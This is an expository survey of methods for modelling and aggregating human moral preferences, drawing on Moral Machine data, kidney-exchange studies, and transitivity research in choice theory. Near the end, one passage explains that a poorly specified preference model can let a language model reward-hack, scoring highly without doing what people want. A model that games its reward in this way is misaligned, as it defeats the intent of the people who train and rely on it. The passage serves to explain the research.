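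Another remedy is to use each person's answers to help estimate other people's weights. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assumed that the weights of people in a group are normally distributed, as in a random-coefficient logit. They also replaced the character types with more abstract features, such as being old or being a doctor, so that an answer about one character helps to predict answers about others. The model learns which weights are correlated, so if people who value infants also tend to value pregnant women, an answer about infants shifts the estimates for both.

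Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 people. They trained models on eight answers per person, for samples of 4 to 128 people, and tested them on the other five. Their group-based model predicted better than shared weights, which ignore differences between people, and better than separate individual models, which ignore similarities. Adding people improved the group-based model but could not improve the separate ones. This is evidence that personal weights can help even with eight answers each, provided that the model also uses other people's answers.

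Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, considered 13 comparisons per person too few for accurate individual models, so they instead fitted one model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses. Each country gets one vote regardless of its population. Each model again assumes shared weights, this time among the people of one country. Better individual models would avoid that assumption but would still require a rule for combining them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, points out that a good rule for combining models can't make up for bad models.

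### What a minority gets from the average

Averaging people's weight vectors can serve a minority poorly, even if each vector models its person perfectly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a population of two groups, each with its own weight vector of length one. Giving every vector the same length prevents anyone from gaining influence through a longer one, but it also assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

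Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, so the two groups disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. It gives the minority's answer on a share of the disputed pairs equal to the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. Their formula gives the following results when everyone reports their weights honestly.

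| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 26% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. It still does better under averaging than under a majority vote on each dilemma, where it would lose every dispute. Under averaging, the minority wins when its preference is strong enough to outweigh the majority's larger numbers. Maximising average utility requires this, so whether the shortfall is unfair depends on whether a minority deserves a proportional share of decisions or only equal weight in the average.

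The minority can lose even this influence if people answer strategically. Suppose 60% of people have the vector (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1), so each group cares about a different feature. If everyone reports honestly, the average is (0.6, 0.4) and the minority wins 37% of disputes. If the majority reports (0.745, −0.667) instead, the average becomes (0.447, 0), which points exactly in the majority's true direction, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't improve its result by reporting a different vector, because (0, 1) already pulls the average as far as possible towards the minority's true direction.

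Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find such a report. They also look for equilibria, in which neither group can gain by changing only its own report. An equilibrium exists when the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 40% minority, the limit is about 138°. Beyond the limit, no equilibrium exists. In every equilibrium, the majority wins all the disputes.

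These results assume that people can report their weights directly and know enough about other people's weights to exploit them. The Moral Machine's visitors answered 13 dilemmas on a site built to study how people make such decisions, so they had little reason to answer strategically. Strategic answering would become a danger if a manufacturer or government announced that the answers would control real cars.

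Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. In their two-group model, taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, and no reason to lie. But the outcome depends on luck and ignores everyone who wasn't picked, which is hard to accept for decisions about who dies.

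Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, keep a single shared vector but average directions instead of weights. Their angular mean is the vector that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's vectors. With two groups whose vectors are not exact opposites, the minority moves the mean from the majority's vector towards its own by a fraction of the angle equal to its share of the population, so a 40% minority wins 40% of disputes. For any number of groups, they prove that if the features are spread evenly in all directions, the collective ranking agrees with each group's ranking on at least a fraction of pairs equal to that group's share of the population. This general guarantee is weaker than a proportional share of disputes, because it also counts the pairs on which everyone agrees.

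The angular mean has a drawback when people's preferences are exact opposites. If 60% of people want more of a feature and 40% want less of it, the angular mean lies 72° from the majority's vector, which requires putting most of its weight on features that neither group cares about. The minority gets its way 40% of the time, in proportion to its size, but this is more like a lottery than a compromise, because the minority wins when those irrelevant features happen to favour the option it prefers.

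### Letting the models vote

Chandak and colleagues kept the country models separate and had them vote on each decision. They wanted any group of voters who always agree to approve of a share of decisions roughly equal to the group's share of voters. One of their methods, proportional approval voting, counts a voter's first approved decision as 1 point, the second as ½, the third as ⅓, and so on, and picks the series of decisions with the most points. If 60 voters always want one thing and 40 always want another, the larger group gets six of ten decisions and the smaller gets four.

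The experiment compared five rules that aim for proportionality with ordinary approval voting and with a single model trained on an equal number of responses from every country. Each test had 100 decisions, each with 100 possible outcomes, and each country approved only its favourite outcome. The single model made the same choice as approval voting in 84% of decisions. Under the five proportionality rules, satisfaction was more evenly spread across countries and was higher at the 25th percentile. Training on equal numbers of responses therefore did not make the single model's decisions balanced across countries. But that model was fitted to pooled responses, so the experiment doesn't directly test the averaging of separate models.

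Proportional voting has drawbacks too. A rule that shares out decisions over time must account for who won earlier ones, so a car could treat two identical accidents differently. Proportional approval voting also requires all the dilemmas in advance, although another of the rules, sequential Phragmén, can be applied to them one at a time. Chandak and colleagues note that none of the rules that meet their proportionality requirements can fully remove the incentive to misreport preferences.

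*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses country models to decide which policies, each a set of moral weights, society should find acceptable. One of its rules gives minorities a veto. A fifth of the countries can block a policy if they all disapprove of it and there is a set of more than 80% of the policies that they all prefer to it. Dong and colleagues ran 60 Moral Machine tests with 137 countries and 100 randomly drawn policies. Requiring a simple majority never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked in these tests, but it did in 37 of 60 tests based on a kidney-allocation survey. Every Moral Machine test included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved.

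Such agreement makes the choice of rule less important. Baharav and colleagues found the same on three datasets, including the Moral Machine. All the rules they tried gave every group its proportional share on the original data, and the rules differed clearly only on subsets selected for more disagreement. Chandak and colleagues likewise had to choose outcomes that divided the countries, because countries usually had very similar preferences over randomly drawn outcomes.

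However, agreement between country models is weak evidence of agreement between people. If every country were split 60 to 40 in the same way, all the country models would be identical, and a vote among them would be unanimous even though 40% of the people in every country disagreed with the result.

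## Whether kidney allocation choices follow a weighted sum

Each visitor to the Moral Machine answered too few dilemmas to show whether their choices follow a weighted sum. Researchers studying kidney transplants have asked fewer people many more questions each. They first gave everyone the same scores, then let the weights vary between people, and then examined whether people add up weighted features at all.

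### Eight patients and one set of scores

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. A computer program searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break the ties.

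Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which patient attributes should count, then gave each of the three most popular answers two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices in total. The researchers pooled these choices and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each profile. The table sets the best profile's score at zero. Its last column shows the weighted sum closest to these scores, which subtracts 2.4 for being 70, 2.0 for heavy drinking and 1.2 for skin cancer.

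| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 77% | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 63% | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| 70 | rare | no | 56% | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 44% | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 36% | −3.7 | −3.8 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 24% | −4.5 | −4.6 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 6% | −5.9 | −5.8 |

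The pooled choices are very close to a weighted sum. Replacing the eight free scores with three weights changes each predicted choice rate by at most about 4 percentage points. But the survey could not have revealed most departures from linearity. Each attribute has only two values, so however a person turns age into priority, the survey measures only the difference between 30 and 70. It could reveal an interaction, such as cancer mattering more in a young patient than in an old one, but opposite interactions in different people could cancel in the pooled answers.

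Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between solutions with the maximum number of transplants, because they had not asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. In their simulation of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the best profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the worst. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because of their blood types, such as those in which the patient has type O.

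Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, hardly changed the matches. Only the order of the profiles mattered, and many different weights produce that order. They only need to lower the score less for cancer than for heavy drinking, less for heavy drinking than for being 70, and less for being 70 than for cancer and heavy drinking together. A tie-breaking rule like this one can therefore work as intended even if its weights are far from accurate.

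### A new set of weights for each donor

Because the program uses a single order, it never breaks a tie in favour of a young heavy drinker over a young light drinker when neither has cancer, even though the fitted scores imply that about 9% of choices favour the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaced the shared scores with a random-coefficient logit, in which the three weights follow a normal distribution across people. The fit uses each respondent's 28 choices together, as Revelt and Train's did for electricity customers.

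Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the program draws a weight vector from this distribution. It uses the vector to score the patients who could receive that pair's donated kidney. The vector represents a random member of the surveyed population and does not depend on the donor's views.

Freedman judged the three methods by how each recipient's profile ranked under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median rank over 50 simulations was 4.06 when the program treated all patients equally, 3.66 with the single set of scores, and 3.24 with the drawn weights. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. Patients with the top profile almost always got a match under the single set of scores. Drawing weights brought every profile's match rate closer to the rate under equal treatment, so the three most popular profiles lost some matches to the other five.

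The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same drawn weights were used to choose the recipient and to judge the choice, while the single set of scores was judged using weights that had no part in its choice. If another random person judged each match instead, drawn weights would probably do worse than the single set of scores. In a population split 60 to 40 on some choice, following the majority matches that person's preference 60% of the time, while following a randomly drawn person matches it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Like the Moral Machine rule that picks one person at random, drawn weights let less common views sometimes decide, but leave part of the outcome to luck.

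### The same question over two weeks

Both methods assume that each person has a fixed set of weights. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tests how steady people's answers are. The researchers invited people to as many as ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each, and analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another. The patients in the larger study differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, and body weight. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and features rearranged on the screen.

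On the repeated pairs with an obvious answer, more than 99% of choices went to the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their minds. On the pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs.

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers, since on one divisive pair they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The closeness of the choice explains more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers and found that people were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The rank correlation between consistency and the difference in scores was 0.54 on the divisive pairs. A Bradley–Terry model with constant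 weights predicts this pattern, so the changed answers do not show that people's weights changed. Under that model, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 1.8 should make their usual choice 86% of the time, which is about the rate in the larger study.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and counted how often two models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same with answers generated by a fixed rule, which goes through the features in a set order and decides by the first one on which the patients differ. The table gives the average agreement for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum.

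| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 85% | 83% |
| Two sessions of the fixed rule | 90% | 89% |
| Two different people | 80% | 78% |

With random forests, which average many decision trees and can represent thresholds and interactions, agreement within a person was about 80%, compared with 88% or 89% for the fixed rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule contains no noise. Even with constant weights, a person whose choices include ordinary logistic noise would answer somewhat differently each day, so models fitted to those answers would agree less often. The benchmark would need to include noise to separate it from a real change in weights.

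The table probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, which it puts at only about 5 points. Each model of a single session had at most 60 answers to learn from, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error. Weighted sums fitted to two different people pick different patients about one time in five, which is a substantial reason to give people their own weights.

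### How people describe their choices

A weighted sum can predict a person's answers without resembling how they reach them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the US public in 2024. Each participant discussed which features of a patient should count, then explained three choices between patients. Two of the three choices were the same for everyone and came from pairs on which earlier participants had often changed their answers.

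Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Several counted waiting time only once it reached the 5-to-10-year range that the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis. Others let one feature change the importance of another. Two said a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

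The importance of a feature could also depend on the other patient. One participant gave more weight to waiting time in the third comparison than in the second because the two patients were closer on everything else. Several participants ignored a feature when the difference between the patients was small. In difficult cases, eight participants based their decision on a single feature, while four gave each patient points. Four of the 20 changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

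A linear model can handle some of these departures more easily than others. New features can represent a threshold or an interaction, for example one that equals 1 for any dependents and 0 for none, or one that equals 1 only if the patient is young and has children. But no feature of a patient can represent a weight that depends on who the other patient is, because the patient would then need a different score against each other patient. Such rules can also make a person's choices circular, so that they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a person changes their mind, the model needs new weights from then on.

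The interviews also contain evidence for weighted sums. The researchers showed participants five descriptions of how they might have decided, including gut feeling and a set of if-then rules. Many chose the description in which a person assigns weights to features and adds them up, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Neither these answers nor the explanations directly show how people decide. Some participants seemed to describe the policy they would recommend to a hospital instead of the method they had just used, and three comparisons are too few to check whether someone follows a stated rule.

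### A learned rule for each feature

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn thresholds from a person's choices. It works in two stages. First it passes each feature through its own rule, and then it adds the results and compares the totals as a Bradley–Terry model does:

P(a over b) = σ(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(bᵢ)),

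where aᵢ is patient a's value on feature i and hᵢ is the rule for that feature. If every rule is a straight line, hᵢ(aᵢ) = wᵢaᵢ, this is the ordinary linear model. A rule can also jump at a threshold, flatten out, or ignore the feature. In the fuller version, the rules for the other features can depend on the value of one context feature, so that years of life gained might count only for patients without dependents.

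Cousins and colleagues derive this form from five axioms about choice probabilities:

- Complementarity: the probability of choosing a over b and the probability of choosing b over a add up to one, whichever patient comes first.
- Weak transitivity: the probabilities for a over b and for b over c determine the probability for a over c, through a continuous function.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom the patient would win with exactly that probability.
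- Noninteractive compositionality: if two features of a patient change, the effects of the separate changes determine the effect of both together.
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: the same holds for all features outside a chosen set of context features, which may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has a score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between their scores. The curve must be logistic if choices among three or more patients also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that led to the wrong prediction in the example of red and blue buses. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate rules, one for each feature. Using the fifth instead lets the rules depend on the context features. None of the axioms requires the rules to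 be straight lines, so a linear model needs a further assumption.

The model therefore drops linearity but keeps one score for each patient. It can represent the participant who considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, but it can't represent the one who gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

One of the simulated decision-makers in the experiments shows how the two stages work. It gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds normally distributed noise to the difference in points. Suppose patient A has one dependent and has waited seven years, patient B has three dependents and has waited six years, and both would gain the same number of years. The first stage gives A 1 + 1 = 2 points and B 1 + 0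 = 1 point. With a one-point lead, A is chosen 84% of the time. A linear model favours B unless it gives one year of waiting more weight than two dependents. When Cousins and colleagues fitted their model to 1,000 of this decision-maker's choices, it recovered both the jump at the first dependent and the jump after six years of waiting.

They also tested the model on real people's answers, which Boerstler and colleagues had collected, after removing the repeated pairs. This left 15 people with about 383 answers each and 40 with about 330 each. For each person, they fitted every model to 70% of the answers and measured its accuracy on the rest, repeating this 20 times. The table gives the average accuracy.

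| Model, fitted separately to each person | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Bradley–Terry with neural-network scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

On the simulated people, who followed rules taken from the interviews, the two-stage model beat the weighted sum by 4 points. It did best for four of the five people. The fifth counted how many features favoured each patient. That count depends on which other patient they are compared with, so a single score per patient cannot express the rule exactly.

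On real people's choices, the two-stage model was at most 1 percentage point more accurate than the weighted sum on average, and the two had similar accuracy for every participant. For one participant, the two-stage model learned that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and that extra decades of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. These rules resemble what people said in the interviews. But the two-stage model predicted 78% of this participant's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, and both figures varied by 4 or 5 points between repetitions. The difference is too small to show that the participant used those rules.

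The decision trees, which consist entirely of thresholds, are more flexible than the weighted sum but predicted real people's choices much worse. The trees may have needed more data, but the result does not support the idea that people mostly follow a branching sequence of rules.

### Good predictions from a wrong description

Psychologists had noticed decades earlier that weighted sums are better at predicting people's judgments than at describing how people make them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which researchers fitted a weighted sum to each judge's predictions of outcomes such as psychiatric diagnoses or students' grades. The sums simulated the judges well, although the judges were not calculating weighted averages. Dawes calls a model "paramorphic" if it reproduces someone's judgments but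 not the process behind them.

These models often predicted the outcome better than the judges they imitated. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while the models of their predictions reached 0.50. This advantage need not come from applying a judge's policy more consistently, since weights drawn at random, with only their signs fixed in advance, reached 0.51 on average, and equal weights reached 0.60. A weighted sum can therefore predict well without having found anyone's true weights.

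Dawes explains this by noting that weights near the best ones predict almost as well as the best ones, which others call a flat maximum. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different feature. A higher value of each feature should always move the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Researchers can often arrange this in advance, and Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* describes recoding the predictors to do so. Most of the kidney features meet this condition for most people. For example, more years of life gained rarely count against a patient. Body weight may not meet it, because someone could give lower priority to both underweight and obese patients.

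Personal weights still matter despite this robustness. A correlation of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37° between the two weight vectors. If differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, two people with those weights choose different patients in about 20% of pairs. That error may be tolerable for a university's rough ranking of applicants, but it is more serious when each disputed pair decides who gets a kidney.

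Some disputes about weights disappear once people look at the options. Dawes describes how Denver officials choosing a bullet for the police could not agree how to weigh stopping power against injuries and danger to bystanders. Two researchers gave the three considerations equal weight and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all of them. People could therefore prefer it without agreeing on the weights, and the city adopted it.

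A linear model can predict choices accurately in ordinary cases and still fail in unusual ones. Suppose a person gives a patient 1 point for each decade of life gained and 0.8 points for having dependents, regardless of how many. She compares patients who have zero, one or two dependents and would gain one, two or three decades. A linear model fitted to her choices will give about 0.4 points per dependent. Within the survey, it picks the same patient as she does whenever she has a preference, so testing it on held-out choices would not show that its rule differs from hers.

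She now has to choose between a patient with six dependents and a patient with one dependent who would gain an extra decade. The linear model gives the first patient a lead of 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 point and predicts that she will choose that patient 73% of the time. By her own rule, the second patient leads by 1 point, so she will choose that one 73% of the time. More comparisons from the original survey would not correct the error, but comparisons that include patients with many dependents would, as would asking her why two dependents count the same as one.

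The difference also matters when someone has to justify a decision. Someone using the linear model to do so would have to say that every additional child adds to a patient's priority, which this person rejects. Cousins and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough for a system that recommends products, but argue that medical and moral decisions need models whose reasoning people can check. They have not yet tested whether users understand or trust the rules their model learns.

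Dawes's case for replacing judges with linear models is also harder to make here. In the studies of grades and diagnoses, researchers could compare both the judge and the model with what happened, but a kidney survey has no correct answer outside the participants' own judgments. A model that leaves out a participant's change of mind between Monday and Friday may be removing noise, but if it leaves out the view that one orphaned child is as serious as two, it replaces a considered moral position with a different one. Accuracy on typical patients doesn't show which has happened.

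Reward models for language models routinely have to score unusual responses, because training searches for responses with high scores. Cousins and colleagues warn that an unsuitable model of people's preferences can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people want. For example, if annotators compared only answers with at most two examples and preferred two to one, a positive linear weight on the number of examples will give an answer with ten a higher score than any answer they saw.

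## Cyclic choices that no single score can represent

Some rules that people described in the kidney interviews can make a person's choices circular. Adding features does not help a linear model represent such a cycle.

Any model that gives each item one score predicts that people will usually choose the item with the higher score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so the model must predict that people will usually choose A over C. Preferences that follow this pattern are transitive. Linearity does not cause this constraint, since it applies to a neural network that outputs a single number as much as to a sum of two features. Replacing the logistic curve with another rising curve does not remove it either.

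One-score models require more than the absence of cycles. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, distinguish several grades of transitivity for choice rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong version requires that A then beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All models that pass a difference in scores through a rising curve satisfy the strong version, so none of them can fit a cycle. The 60/40 population also satisfies it. Its choices break the Bradley–Terry odds rule, but a curve that levels off at 60% would fit them.

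### Consistent people, circular majorities

A cycle can come from one person who chooses inconsistently, or from a group of people who are each consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the group version in 1785. Suppose three chatbot answers, A, B and C, have ratings from 1 to 3 for accuracy, clarity and warmth. A's ratings are (3, 1, 2), B's are (2, 3, 1) and C's are (1, 2, 3). Three people value all three qualities, but each gives triple weight to a different one.

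| Person | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | (3, 1, 1) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | (1, 3, 1) | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Mei | (1, 1, 3) | 10 | 8 | 12 |

Priya and Mei prefer A to B, Priya and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Mei prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one. A shared linear model fitted to these choices gives the three qualities equal weight, so the answers tie and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A model with separate weights for each person predicts every choice correctly.

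Personal weights do not determine which answer the group should pick, since each answer loses to another by two votes to one. Halpern and colleagues describe a solution from voting theory called a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Here each answer gets a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a lottery of this kind.

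If a single person's choices form a cycle, personal weights can't represent them either, because they still give each item one score. The frequency of such cycles therefore matters for any method that fits a separate linear model to each person.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles in individual people's choices. He designed five gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a lower payoff.

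| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected that some people comparing neighbouring gambles would overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and take the higher payoff. Between a and e that difference is easy to see, so the same people should choose e. This rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, decides by one feature when the options differ enough on it, and otherwise by another.

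Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers fitted the pattern, which meant favouring the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and favouring e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

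Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and five of those six cycles were statistically significant by Tversky's test. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

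Because of the screening, six out of eight can't be used to estimate how common cycles are. Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and he found that they depended on the design. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 passed the same screening with these gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps in the chance of winning.

### One person with several rankings

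Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this takes a majority vote among one person's choices, and majority votes can go in a circle even when every voter is consistent. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest. Her choices can form the same two-to-one cycle as those of Priya, Tom and Mei, although she follows a sensible ranking every day.

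The statistical dispute is therefore about what transitive preferences imply for repeated choices. If a person has one fixed ranking and makes occasional errors, weak stochastic transitivity is a natural test. Regenwetter and colleagues instead let the ranking vary from moment to moment and require only that it be transitive at each moment. Let P(xy) be the share of moments at which the person prefers x to y. She must prefer x to y and y to z at the same time in at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1 of all moments, and at each of those she also prefers x to z. This gives the triangle inequality:

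P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

If choices among up to five options satisfy every such inequality, some mixture of rankings can explain them. The professor's choices do, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If someone chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 70% of the time, the total is 1.1, which violates the inequality even though their majority choices contain no cycle.

Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%. Adding the first two proportions and subtracting the third gives 1.15, but a mixture of rankings allows at most 1. With only 20 choices per pair, however, sampling error can easily push the total over that limit. Regenwetter and colleagues test all of this participant's violations together and calculate a p-value of 0.34, so the data are compatible with a mixture of rankings.

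Tversky's significance test also used the wrong distribution. When a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the data violate some of them, the best-fitting choice rates lie on the boundary of what the hypothesis allows, so the usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity significant. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities for the eight participants, they also found one significant violation, and another was borderline at the 0.05 level.

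They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices per pair for three sets of gambles: Tversky's, with payoffs in 2007 dollars; a set with equal expected values; and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 resulting records violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. A 5% error rate would produce about that many by chance.

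These results undermine the claim that people often have stable circular preferences, but they do not rule such preferences out. Suppose someone has a true cycle over three options and follows it with probability p on every pair. Their choices violate the triangle inequality only if p is above two thirds, so a person who departs from their cycle more than a third of the time would pass. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test rejects 77% of alternatives drawn at random from those that violate the inequalities, but a mild cycle is closer to satisfying them than most of these alternatives are. They also accept that a mixture of circular preferences might fit the same data.

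If their explanation is right, the false assumption is that each person's weights stay the same. A single score could still describe a person's choices at any given moment, and a distribution of weights for each person could describe their choices over time. Changing weights may be why some people answer the same kidney question differently on different days, though ordinary noise can also explain their answers.

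### Comparing vectors instead of scores

A developer who wants to represent cycles, whatever their source, has to give up the single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace it with a vector in their General Preference Model. In the simplest version, a language model turns each response into two numbers, p and q. The log-odds of choosing response i over response j are

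s(i, j) = pᵢqⱼ − qᵢpⱼ.

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two choice probabilities add up to one. If q has the same value c for every response, then s = c(pᵢ − pⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. For longer vectors, s is the sum of the original expression over successive pairs of numbers. With long enough vectors, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds.

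To represent a cycle, place the three responses at equal distances around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Then:

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or 70%. The full model also multiplies the log-odds by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 0.8 would lower the probability to 67%, which matches the two-to-one majorities among Priya, Tom and Mei.

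The General Preference Model can match the majorities, but it has no information about who is choosing, so it can predict at most two thirds of these three people's answers correctly. Personal weights predict all of them. The General Preference Model's advantage is that it can represent the group's cycle, or a cycle in one person's choices if a developer trains it on that person alone.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the General Preference Model on cycles they constructed themselves. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, and compared each pair of responses on a different quality so that the preferences formed a cycle. The model got 100% of these comparisons right, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63%. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry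 could not have exceeded 67%. The experiment confirms that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but no person or language model had expressed these circular preferences.

They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better response with a worse one. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for models built on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% for models built on Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B.

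### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The two-number version has a weakness of its own. A response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and a cycle never fits inside a half-circle, so no response can beat every member of a cycle. Longer vectors solve this for some cycles but not for all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score back in. In their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the log-odds are

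s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + (the General Preference Model's term).

A good enough response can now have a score r high enough to beat everything in the cycle.

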